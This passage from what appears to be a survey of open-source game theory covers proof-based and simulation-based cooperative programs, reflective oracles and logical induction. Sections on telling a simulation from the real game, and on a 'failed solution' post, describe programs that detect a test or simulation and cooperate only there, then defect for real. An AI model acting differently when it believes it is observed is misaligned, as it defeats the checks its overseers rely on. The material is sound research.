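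This is a question about consistency. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that DUPOC is CUPOD, so a few extra lines turn a proof that the search finds nothing into a proof that the system has no contradiction of length up to roughly k. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n characters ends in a contradiction. The system can prove Con(n) for each particular n, since there are finitely many proofs to check. Duclaux and colleagues cite a result of Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák that such a proof needs at least n^ε characters, for some fixed ε above 0. As far as they know, nobody has determined whether a proof of about n characters exists.

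Twelve programs make 78 pairings, counting each program against itself. Duclaux and colleagues settle 69 of them, and the other nine depend on whether a proof fits within the reasoning limit. They normally assume it doesn't, and they repeat their equilibrium and population experiments assuming it does.

### Programs that prove a conditional

DUPOC cooperates only if it proves outright that its opponent will cooperate. It might seem more natural to ask whether the opponent will cooperate *if I do*. Critch and colleagues' CIMCIC(k), "cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation", searches for a proof of this statement:

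"If CIMCIC(k) cooperates with this opponent, this opponent cooperates with CIMCIC(k)."

The agent cooperates if it finds a proof of the statement that is at most k characters long, and defects otherwise. It cannot be exploited. If it cooperates, it has found a proof, so by soundness the statement is true. Its cooperation also satisfies the statement's condition, so the opponent cooperates too.

Two CIMCICs cooperate for large k, even though each is prepared to cooperate only if the other does. When they are exact copies, the statement each tries to prove has the form "if p, then p", which is trivially provable. CIMCIC and DUPOC also cooperate with each other, but showing this requires the bounded theorem. Let p(k) be the statement that both cooperate. Given a proof of p(k) with at most k/2 characters, adding a few lines gives each program the proof it searches for. Both searches then succeed,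 so p(k) is true. Using f(k) = k/2 leaves room for the extra lines.

With unlimited proof search, CIMCIC would do the same as FairBot. If the system proves that CIMCIC's cooperation implies the opponent's, it can also prove that CIMCIC finds that proof and cooperates, and therefore that the opponent cooperates.

DIMCID(k) applies the same idea to defection. It defects if it proves "if DIMCID(k) cooperates with this opponent, this opponent defects", and otherwise it cooperates. Critch and colleagues ask what it does against CooperateBot, which they label an "easy" question, and answer that both cooperate. This is presumably because CooperateBot never defects, so there is no proof that it will.

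Duclaux and colleagues show that this answer is wrong, and that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. Let p be "DIMCID(k) defects" and q be "the opponent defects". In logic, "if not p, then q" means the same as "p or q". A proof of p alone is therefore almost a proof of what DIMCID is looking for. This gives the usual circle:

1. If p has a short proof, then "p or q" has a short proof.
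2. If "p or q" has a short proof, DIMCID finds it and defects, so p is true.
3. Hence if p has a short proof, p is true.
4. By the bounded Löb theorem, p is provable for all large k.

This argument doesn't depend on the opponent's action q. Against CooperateBot, the statement "if DIMCID cooperates, CooperateBot defects" is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. DIMCID gets 3 and CooperateBot gets −1.

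CIMCIC's conditional would also be true if CIMCIC defected, but this causes no problem because a sound system cannot contain a short proof that CIMCIC defects. Such a proof would supply a proof of the conditional and make CIMCIC cooperate. Critch and colleagues' "easy" example supports their case for studying single matches first.

### The ten open problems

Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems. Duclaux and colleagues return to the list in an appendix, which reports on four of them:

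| Problem | Question | Status in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can a proof of Löb's theorem refer to itself as a whole? | Not addressed |
| 2 | When does a population containing DUPOCs evolve to reward legible cooperation? | Not addressed |
| 3 | What happens when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k)? | Solved for their proof system: (D, C) |
| 4 | Can two DUPOCs run, halt and cooperate on an ordinary computer? | Not addressed |
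| 5 | What happens when CUPOD(k) meets CIMCIC(k)? | Reduced to questions about short consistency proofs |
| 6 | What happens when DUPOC(k) meets DIMCID(k)? | Solved for large k: (D, D) |
| 7 | Is there a general logic of provability that tracks proof lengths? | Not addressed |
| 8 | Can the program that works out matches between modal agents also report the proof lengths they need? | Not addressed |
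| 9 | Is there a version of PrudentBot with limited proofs? | Yes, by construction |
| 10 | Can a program with limited proofs handle a third action that is worse than defection? | Not addressed |

The answer to Problem 6 follows directly from the result about DIMCID. DIMCID always defects when k is large, so DUPOC cannot prove that DIMCID cooperates, and it defects too.

For problem 5, Duclaux and colleagues narrow the answer to three cases. If CIMCIC proves within its limit that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate. If CIMCIC finds no such proof but CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues had already listed these three possible outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues add the link to consistency, which explains why nobody had been able to choose among them.

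The positive answer to problem 9 is not very encouraging, because a bounded PrudentBot is easy to write but doesn't easily keep PrudentBot's good results. It looks for proofs of PrudentBot's two conditions, with a limit of k characters on each proof. To prove that DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot, it has to prove that DUPOC(k)'s own proof search fails. The original PrudentBot uses PA+1 for this, but Duclaux and colleagues write that with limited proofs there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit.

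| Opponent | Unlimited PrudentBot | Bounded, if failures are too long to certify | Bounded, if the certificates fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| FairBot or DUPOC | C, C | D, D | C, C |
| PrudentBot | C, C | D, D | C, C |

So unless short certificates exist, the bounded PrudentBot fails to cooperate even with its own copy. DUPOC does better against its own copy, but it cooperates with CooperateBot when it could defect. Critch and colleagues had hoped that bounded PrudentBots might drive CooperateBots out of a population and so leave DefectBots worse off. A PrudentBot that cannot cooperate with other PrudentBots seems poorly suited to this.

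Problem 10 concerns a Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and does more harm. A sensible program would aim first for mutual cooperation, then for mutual defection, and encroach only as a last resort. Here again, the program's second search should matter only if the first has failed, and it's unclear how to apply the bounded theorem to such a program.

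### A machine-checked version

Arguments of this kind are easy to get wrong, as DIMCID shows. Duclaux and colleagues therefore translated their results into Lean 4, in about 159,000 lines with some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. They believe this is the first formalisation of open-source game theory with limited reasoning. They designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and language models from Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable families wrote most of the code over about two months.

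Readers do not have to trust the models, because Lean's core program checks every proof regardless of who wrote it. The proofs use no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. As with Berns's formalisation, people still have to check the definitions. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the number that need checking to ten, although readers must also trust the existing library of mathematical logic that the work uses.

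About 96,000 of the lines concern one requirement. If a statement has a proof of n characters, the system must be able to prove that such a proof exists, and this second proof must not be too long. Critch and colleagues had assumed that its length is at most proportional to n. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker limit, a polynomial in n of degree 16. This is enough for the bounded Löb theorem, which uses the limit only for proofs whose length grows like a power of log k. The length of the second proof is then also at most a power of log k, which is far smaller than k when k is large.

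However, "eventually" can mean only at very large values of k. For ordinary values, (log₂ k)¹⁶ is much larger than k, and it stays below k only once k exceeds about 3 × 10³². The proofs may actually require far less than the limit that Duclaux and colleagues established, but their theorem does not guarantee that two DUPOCs will cooperate at any value of k that a computer could use.

### The cost of searching

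Searching through all strings in alphabetical order is too slow to be practical. With 100 printable characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, and each extra character multiplies the number by 100. Critch and colleagues accept that this is "terribly inefficient" and credit Oesterheld with the objection that it may take a prohibitive amount of computation. Duclaux and colleagues' Lean code proves what the programs would do if run, but it doesn't run the searches either.

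Critch and colleagues reply that the bounded theorem does not depend on the order of the search. If the first string on the list is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs find it and halt within a fraction of a second. More realistically, a program could begin with the kinds of proof that tend to work and use the search methods of existing proof assistants. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs built this way could cooperate on an ordinary computer, which is their fourth open problem. They acknowledge that the more freely designers may write their programs, the longer it takes to verify them.

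The reply is convincing for programs whose designers expected to meet each other and know roughly what the proof will look like. It helps much less when there is no proof to find, because DUPOC then has to search its whole list before defecting, whatever the order. A designer could save time against DefectBot by having DUPOC also look for a proof that the opponent defects and stop as soon as it finds one. This wouldn't help against CUPOD(k). CUPOD cooperates, so there is no proof that it defects, and no proof that it cooperates fits within k characters.

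## Cooperation by simulating the other program

DUPOC(k) has no way to learn that CUPOD(k) cooperates, because no proof of this fits within k characters. Running CUPOD(k) would reveal its action directly. A program could simulate its opponent in this way and copy the result:

```
def MirrorBot(opponent_source):
    return run(opponent_source, MirrorBot.source)
```

Here `run(p, q)` runs program p with q's text as its input. MirrorBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, but two MirrorBots playing each other never finish, because each run starts another.

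### A small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixes this with one extra step. A program called εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise does what MirrorBot does:

```
def eGroundedFairBot(opponent_source):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return C
    return run(opponent_source, eGroundedFairBot.source)
```

Suppose two copies meet and each run ends the chain with probability ε = 0.05. The chain reaches n nested simulations with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for n = 100. This probability shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, or 19. The innermost run returns C, the run that started it copies C, and so on up to the real program, so the two copies always cooperate. Two versions with different wording and different values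 of ε also always cooperate, as long as at least one value is above 0.

Could another program do better against εGroundedFairBot? Suppose an opponent cooperates with probability p. εGroundedFairBot cooperates outright with probability ε, and copies a simulated C with probability (1 − ε)p. The opponent gets 3 whenever εGroundedFairBot cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates itself, so its average payoff is

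3(ε + (1 − ε)p) − p = 3ε + p(2 − 3ε).

When ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff rises with its probability p of cooperating, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. When ε is 2/3, every p gives it 2. Two εGroundedFairBots are therefore in equilibrium whenever 0 < ε ≤ 2/3.

| ε | Average nested simulations against a copy | DefectBot's average payoff | εGroundedFairBot's average payoff against DefectBot |
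|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

With a larger ε, εGroundedFairBot needs less computation but loses more to defectors. Unlike FairBot and DUPOC, it can be exploited, although a designer can make the expected loss as small as the available computing power allows.

εGroundedFairBot also responds less harshly than FairBot to occasional defection. Oesterheld told Filan, in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that it is unclear how much a program should punish an opponent for defecting 5% more often. With ε = 0.05, εGroundedFairBot defects 4.75% of the time against an opponent that defects 5% of the time. FairBot would always defect against this opponent, because there is no proof that the opponent cooperates.

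### Telling a simulation from the real game

The payoff calculation uses the same p for the simulated opponent and the real one because both run the same code on the same input, εGroundedFairBot's text. Nothing in that input indicates whether the opponent is running in the simulation or in the real game.

If the opponent can tell a simulation from the real game, perhaps because it has access to a clock or to a record of which program started it, it can cooperate whenever it is simulated and defect when the game is real. εGroundedFairBot always cooperates with an opponent that does this, so the opponent gets 3 instead of 2 and the equilibrium no longer holds. Whoever runs the simulation has to hide every such clue.

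### Strategies from repeated games

Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to tit for tat. The innermost run corresponds to the first round, in which tit for tat cooperates, and each run above it corresponds to a later round, in which tit for tat copies the opponent's previous move. Oesterheld generalises this to other two-player games with a program based on a repeated-game strategy. The program plays the strategy's opening move with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and plays the strategy's response. Opponents behave the same way towards such programs as they do towards the original strategy in the repeated game.

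The strategy can depend only on the opponent's last move, because each run gets the result of just one simulation. That excludes grim trigger, which depends on whether the opponent has ever defected.

### Three or more players

Running one opponent is not always enough in a game with three players, but running both can restart the endless computation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer work out what happens. Each run stops with probability ε and otherwise starts two more, so it starts 2 − 2ε on average. If ε is below 1/2, that is more than one, and the simulations tend to multiply. Let h be the probability that a run finishes. It finishes if it stops immediately or if both of its simulations finish, so

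h = ε + (1 − ε)h².

For ε below 1/2, the probability that a run finishes is the smaller solution, ε/(1 − ε), which is about 5% when ε = 0.05.

One way around this is to pick a single opponent at random and copy it. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma where each cooperator gives 1 to everybody and each defector keeps 2. A player who defects gains 1 but causes the other two to defect most of the time, and loses more than 1 from their defections if ε is below 1/3. The players don't need to identify who defected first, because defecting lowers the payoff of every other player.

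In another of their games, it does matter who defected first. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives 3 to every player, or defect and keep 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or take 3 from one of the other two and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, each player gets 6. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses only 3 if player 3 defects in response, so player 1 has to help punish player 2. But if player 1 simulates player 2 and finds a defection, player 2 may have been punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation. Player 1 could then take 3 from the wrong player.

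### A shared list of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solve this by fixing the depth of the simulation before it starts. Suppose all the programs can read the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1, and ε is 0.05. If the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.02, two numbers come before the first one below ε, so the program acts as if it were in round 3 of a repeated game. It first runs all the programs, including itself, on the list starting from 0.02. This puts them in round 1, where they act immediately. It then runs them on the list starting from 0.31, which puts them in round 2. The program now knows every player's actions in the first two rounds and can follow any strategy, including grim trigger.

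The process ends because every simulation starts in an earlier round than the program that ran it. A simulated program cannot determine how many numbers are missing from the front of its list, so it cannot determine whether its action will count.

With a shared list, simulation supports a full folk theorem for any number of players. The theorem covers coordinated lotteries over outcomes, provided that each player gets more than their minimax value. The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues also cover such lotteries for two players.

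Programs may also have private random numbers, which could make a simulated action differ from the real one. The simulation therefore returns a blank instead of an action if the simulated program uses its private numbers, and the strategies can punish blanks as they punish defections.

For small ε, the average running time is infinite if the programs run every simulation from scratch, because with n players the number of simulations grows at least n-fold at each level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so if the programs store and reuse each result, the average time is polynomial in 1/ε, as long as the strategies themselves run in polynomial time.

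*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives another way to ensure that simulations of several opponents eventually stop. The programs consult a shared device that detects how deeply nested a program is and gives every program at that depth the same instruction to stop or continue. The paper uses this method for games in which players also have private information they can disclose.

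### What simulation cannot reach without the list

Without a shared list, each program draws its own random numbers, and some equilibria disappear. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, three pirates divide 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the defectors get 14 each and the others get nothing, except that if all three defect, the third pirate gets nothing. Any pirate can hire a lawyer instead. If at least two do so, the lawyer enforces a split that leaves everyone with 9.

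With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation. Without one, pirate 1 can submit a program that defects with probability 3/4, and does so in all simulations in a match or in none. The other two pirates then each detect the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so at most 9/16 of the time, and pirate 1 averages at least 10.75. If they respond by defecting, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever it defects, and averages at least 10.66. Both averages are higher than what pirate 1 would get by cooperating.

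Cooper and colleagues prove that no programs that use the others' code only by running it can achieve full cooperation, except those that threaten to run forever. They assign each program a depth, the greatest number of nested simulations it starts in a given match. If a program defects only at depth t or more, only programs at depth t + 1 or more can detect the defection.

Let t be the largest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from that depth on. Pirate 2 must reach depth t + 1 with probability at least 3/4 to deter that defection. But pirate 2 could then defect from depth t + 1 on, and pirate 1 must reach depth t + 2 with probability at least 3/4 to deter it. This contradicts the choice of t.

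The pirate game is difficult because the punishments have to coincide. This difficulty doesn't arise if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's action, because then only the probability of each action matters. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the game in which player 1 moves money between the other two both have this form. A folk theorem holds for such games even without shared randomness, though it does not cover coordinated lotteries. In the money-moving game, the three players can sustain full cooperation if ε is below 1/6.

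Sometimes a simpler program can reach an equilibrium that the round-counting programs don't reach. Suppose player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, which doubles it. Player 2 can then return $4 of the $6 or keep everything. If player 2's program ignores its input, player 1's program can safely run it more than once. Let q be the probability that player 2 keeps everything. If player 1 sends the money whenever one simulation returns $4, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q). This is 2.25 at q = 1/4, so cheating sometimes beats the honest payoff of 2. If player 1 requires two simulations to return $4, player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is never above 2, so player 2 gains nothing by cheating. It is still an open question exactly which equilibria simulation can reach without shared randomness.

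### Simulating both players together

A device could simulate the whole interaction and show the result to both players, instead of each program simulating the other. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Vojtech Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer begin with a device that does this once. The real agents watch their simulated copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, then choose their own actions. This doesn't produce cooperation, because an agent that has watched a simulation knows that it is not in one itself. It therefore has nothing to gain by cooperating, so both real agents defect.

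Cooperation becomes possible if the simulated agents have the device too. They first watch a simulation of their own, whose agents watch another, and so on. To end the sequence, the device rejects each request with some probability, say 1%, in which case the agents at that level act immediately. An agent that has watched seven nested simulations could be real or part of an eighth. It should assign only a 1% probability to being real, however many simulations it has watched.

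Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real interaction to the last. Only the real interaction yields payoffs, but nobody knows in advance which round will be last. If the device agrees to simulate with probability γ, the game ends at round t with probability γ^(t−1)(1 − γ). This is also the weight of round t in a repeated game where each round's payoffs count γ times as much as the previous round's, with the weights scaled to sum to 1. Grim trigger therefore sustains cooperation when γ is at least 1/3, as in the repeated game. The device can thus refuse with probability up to 2/3, which is also the limit on ε for εGroundedFairBot.

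The equivalence also brings in the bad equilibria of repeated games. The agents may all defect, or one may force the other to accept being the lone cooperator whenever the number of nested simulations is divisible by 10. Kovarik and colleagues expect joint simulation to improve outcomes in practice, because people would have to agree to use it and would do so only if they expected to gain. That is a good reason to expect an improvement on mutual defection, but both sides could still gain from an agreement that gives one of them almost all of the improvement.

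A known limit on the number of simulations is more damaging. Agents that have watched the maximum number of simulations know they are real, so they defect, and cooperation unravels as it does in the 100-round game.

How easily an agent can recognise a simulation depends on what it has to interact with. Kovarik and colleagues imagine two donors who each give a trusted third party a program that reads the results of earlier simulations and returns an amount to donate. The third party can simulate these programs perfectly, barring security flaws, because they have no other contact with the world. If the programs had to make the donations from the donors' online bank accounts, the third party would need convincing replicas of the banks' systems to simulate them.

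### A shortcut that fails

A forum post, *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, tries to avoid nested simulations by checking whether the opponent is "nice", meaning it cooperates with any program it believes will cooperate with it. The simplest check is to run the opponent against CooperateBot. But an opponent can read CooperateBot's code, recognise the test, and cooperate only during the test.

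The post's second attempt is a program that edits its opponent's code. It replaces the opponent's simulations of it with the answer C, and cooperates if the edited code can no longer return D. This works on εGroundedFairBot, which returns C on both branches after the edit.

However, two copies of the checker defect against each other because the analysis remains unresolved. The checker inspects its opponent instead of simulating it, so its code contains no simulation for the edit to replace.

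The other failure involves BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for at most one second, copies the result if there is one, and otherwise defects. The edit removes the slow simulation, so the check only shows what BudgetBot would do if it already had the result that the checker cooperates. The checker therefore classifies BudgetBot as nice and cooperates. In the real match, BudgetBot may run out of time before it gets that result and defect, leaving the checker with −1. BudgetBot can also run out of time against εGroundedFairBot, but εGroundedFairBot would usually find the defection in its own simulation and copy it.

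A reply to the post suggests giving the programs a total allowance of computing steps, with each program passing part of it to the simulations it starts. This would guarantee that the programs eventually stop, but a program that knew the total and could see how much was left might be able to tell whether it was real or simulated.

### Simulation compared with proof

Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and proof "two sides of the same coin", because a completed simulation proves what the simulated program does. This is true of deterministic programs, but if a program randomises, one simulation gives only a sample of its behaviour, whereas a proof can cover every case.

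Simulation usually takes much less computation than proof search, which may have to check an astronomical number of strings. At ε = 0.05, εGroundedFairBot needs an average of 19 nested simulations against its copy, which takes almost no time if the programs are short. But εGroundedFairBot's running time depends on its opponent. If the opponent runs forever, the simulation does too, whereas DUPOC(k) always halts. The theorems about simulation avoid this problem by excluding programs that don't halt or by treating a failure to halt as defection.

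Both methods tolerate rewritten code better than CliqueBot does. Simulation tolerates more, because a rewrite that leaves a program's behaviour unchanged can still make the shortest proof too long for DUPOC. Cooper and colleagues consider this a practical advantage when the opponent is a large neural network, since proving anything about its output may be impossible but running it is routine. εGroundedFairBot can also cooperate with CUPOD(k), provided CUPOD looks for a proof that its opponent is certain to defect. No such proof exists, because εGroundedFairBot always has some chance of cooperating, so CUPOD cooperates and εGroundedFairBot copies it.

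Designers who choose different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows this for proof searches without a length limit. εGroundedFairBot's code guarantees that it cooperates with FairBot if FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that εGroundedFairBot does. So εGroundedFairBot cooperates if its cooperation is provable, and by Löb's theorem this implies that its cooperation is provable. The argument for CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the conditional that CIMCIC tries to prove follows directly from εGroundedFairBot's code.

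PrudentBot cooperates only with programs that provably defect against DefectBot, so it does not cooperate with εGroundedFairBot, which cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05. CliqueBot cooperates with none of these programs.

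With shared randomness, simulation supports a full folk theorem for any number of players. Oesterheld notes that proof-based programs have not yet yielded one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, though, proof allows PrudentBot to defect against CooperateBot and get a payoff of 3, while εGroundedFairBot cooperates and gets only 2.

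## Predicting an agent that is predicting you

FairBot and εGroundedFairBot both use the opponent's source code to look for a definite answer about what it will do. An agent can instead assign probabilities to the other agent's possible actions, update them as it observes more, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. This works well enough for predicting something like the weather, which isn't also predicting the agent. But when two agents both reason this way, each agent's beliefs are part of what the other has to predict.

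### The grain-of-truth problem

A Bayesian learner assigns a prior probability to each of its hypotheses and raises or lowers it as evidence comes in. In a repeated game, the hypotheses are policies, rules for choosing an action based on the history of play. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that play approaches a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game if all the players know the game, act optimally on their beliefs, and give some positive probability to the policies the others actually use. They called this probability a grain of truth because it can be tiny.

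Their own example is the Prisoner's Dilemma repeated forever, which *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells. Each player believes that the other uses some version of grim trigger, possibly one that starts defecting unprovoked in a fixed round. Suppose A is nearly sure that B will first defect in round 10. A then does best to cooperate through round 8 and defect from round 9 on, getting 3 instead of 2 in round 9. This policy is also a version of grim trigger. A player's best policy is a version of grim trigger whatever its prior over these policies, so the policies each player considers possible include the one the other really uses. The players end up either cooperating forever or, from some round on, defecting forever.

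Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that adding tit for tat to the lists breaks the example. A player who has defected first might now want to cooperate again, in case the other player is using tit for tat and will forgive. This policy is on nobody's list, because grim trigger never returns to cooperation and tit for tat never defects first.

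Adding A's new policy to B's list may not solve the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the addition changes B's beliefs, so B's best policy may change to one that isn't on A's list. Adding that policy to A's list can then change A's best policy, and so on. Listing every possible policy doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give them all positive probability. As Leike and colleagues observe, a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it is learning about, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of policies that contains the best policies of learners who use that same class as their hypotheses.

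### Why perfect prediction fails in matching pennies

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) considers a game of matching pennies between two deterministic programs that have unlimited computing power and each other's source code. The first player wants the coins to match, and the second wants them to differ. Suppose each can predict the other. If the first is going to play heads, the second plays tails. The first predicts this and plays tails too, which contradicts the assumption that it would play heads. Starting from tails leads to the same contradiction, so at least one player must fail to predict the other.

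A halting oracle is an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program eventually stops. A program with access to one can predict ordinary programs, but it cannot in general predict another program that also has access to one.

The usual answer in game theory is that each player chooses heads with probability 1/2. This treats players as special objects with probabilities attached, whereas Fallenstein and colleagues wanted them to be ordinary programs in a world made of programs.

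### Reflective oracles

Their solution is another imaginary device, which programs can consult while they run. A program M and a number p make up a question: does M return 1 with probability greater than p? M may flip coins, and it may consult the same oracle. For programs that always halt and return 0 or 1, a reflective oracle follows these rules:

- If M returns 1 with probability above p, the oracle answers yes.
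- If M returns 1 with probability below p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The last rule prevents contradictions. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If its probability of returning 1 were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer yes and the program would always return 0. If the probability were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer no and the program would always return 1. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2, with the oracle answering yes half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem to prove that some oracle can answer every such question consistently.

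An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u(H) and u(T) be its average payoffs from heads and tails, on a scale from 0 to 1. It writes a program that returns 1 with probability

(u(H) − u(T) + 1)/2

and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, it plays heads, and otherwise tails. The agent never runs its opponent's code to decide, so there is no regress.

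In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the coins to match plays heads with probability p, and the other plays heads with probability q. For the first player, u(H) is q and u(T) is 1 − q, so the formula gives q. The first player therefore always plays heads if q is above 1/2 and always tails if q is below 1/2. The second player does the reverse, depending on p. If q were above 1/2, p would be 1, making q 0. If q were below 1/2, p would be 0, making q 1. So q must be exactly 1/2, and the same reasoning shows that p is 1/2.

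Agents that decide this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and for every Nash equilibrium there is a reflective oracle that leads them to it. The choice among equilibria therefore depends on the oracle. In a dispute between A and B where one should insist and the other yield, one oracle may lead to the equilibrium that favours A and another to the one that favours B, and the theory does not specify which oracle the agents have.

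These agents defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma because they follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by what it causes. Each agent compares its two actions while holding the other's behaviour fixed, and defecting is then better by 1, as in the ordinary game. An agent can therefore predict its opponent without following a rule like FairBot's.

### Learners that can learn about each other

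Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their class contains everything that a program can compute with the help of one fixed oracle. This includes all ordinary computable policies, whether deterministic or random. It also includes the best policy of a Bayesian learner that considers the whole class, because a program with the oracle can compute that policy. Two such learners can therefore have each other among their hypotheses.

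No program can compute a reflective oracle's answers outright. But Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge on each answer. Nobody can tell how close the current guess is. At stage k, their procedure looks for a rough oracle that answers the first k questions to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for at most k steps and checks that the answers don't contradict the results. Then it tries to refine the answers for stage k + 1, and backtracks if it cannot. There are finitely many possibilities at each stage, so the early answers eventually settle.

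The procedure proves that the oracle can be approximated, but it is impractical to run. At stage 10, each of 10 questions has 1,025 possible answers, so there are about 10³⁰ possible rough oracles. The search doesn't need to visit them all, but an agent whose hypotheses include every computable policy would need answers to far more than 10 questions.

Having a grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian learners play matching pennies without knowing that this is the game. The first keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, so the second wins only one round in three. It could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but its prior gives high probability to a world in which playing tails even once means a reward of 0 forever. It therefore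 never tries tails and never learns that there is no such penalty.

Thompson sampling avoids this problem. From time to time, the agent picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true, which makes the agent explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents use Thompson sampling over their class, then in any computable game the probability that each is playing within a small margin of its best response approaches 1. The result covers only the history that actually occurs, so the agents may still respond badly in situations they have never reached.

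The 2016 paper claimed that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies to Bayesian learners who know the game, but it neither proved this nor constructed the class of policies the proof needs. Wyeth and colleagues, who include Leike and Taylor, later did both. They show that such learners converge to something close to a Nash equilibrium in a repeated game without any added exploration. In matching pennies, learners who care little about later rounds end up playing heads and tails about half the time each. This is surprising because a Bayesian learner always has a best policy that involves no randomness. The randomness comes from the oracle, which may answer either way when heads and tails look equally good.

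Earlier impossibility theorems seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar, for example, proved that no class of policies can meet a certain list of reasonable conditions in games like matching pennies. The oracle-based class fails the condition that, for every randomised policy in the class, there must be a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the randomised policy gives more than some minimum probability. The class contains a randomised policy that, at round t, asks the oracle about the t-th program on a list of all programs and does the opposite of the answer. Every deterministic policy in the class is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that the randomised policy would never take.

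The weakest assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit this is hard to justify, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. It assumes a lot, because a shared oracle also determines which equilibrium the players expect when there are several. Two programs whose designers have never been in contact would have no obvious way to share an oracle.

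### Uncertainty about calculations

Without an oracle, an agent may have its opponent's complete source code and still not know what the program returns, because it hasn't had time to work it out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) calls this logical uncertainty, as opposed to empirical uncertainty about the physical world. For example, if a computer's output depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, someone can work it out by thinking for long enough, but no amount of thinking will reveal the output if it depends on a coin toss that nobody in the room saw.

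Ordinary probability theory cannot represent the second kind of uncertainty. If one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, since a mathematical truth follows from anything. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises Halpern and Pass, among others, for still using ordinary probabilities to describe an agent's beliefs about unfinished computations, even though satisfying the laws of probability itself takes computation.

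Logical induction replaces those laws with a test based on a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent's probability for the statement on day n is the price at which it will buy or sell that share that day. Meanwhile, a slow process keeps proving theorems. A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. It exploits the agent's prices if its profits can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The agent is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader, meaning one that a reasonably fast program can run, exploits its prices.

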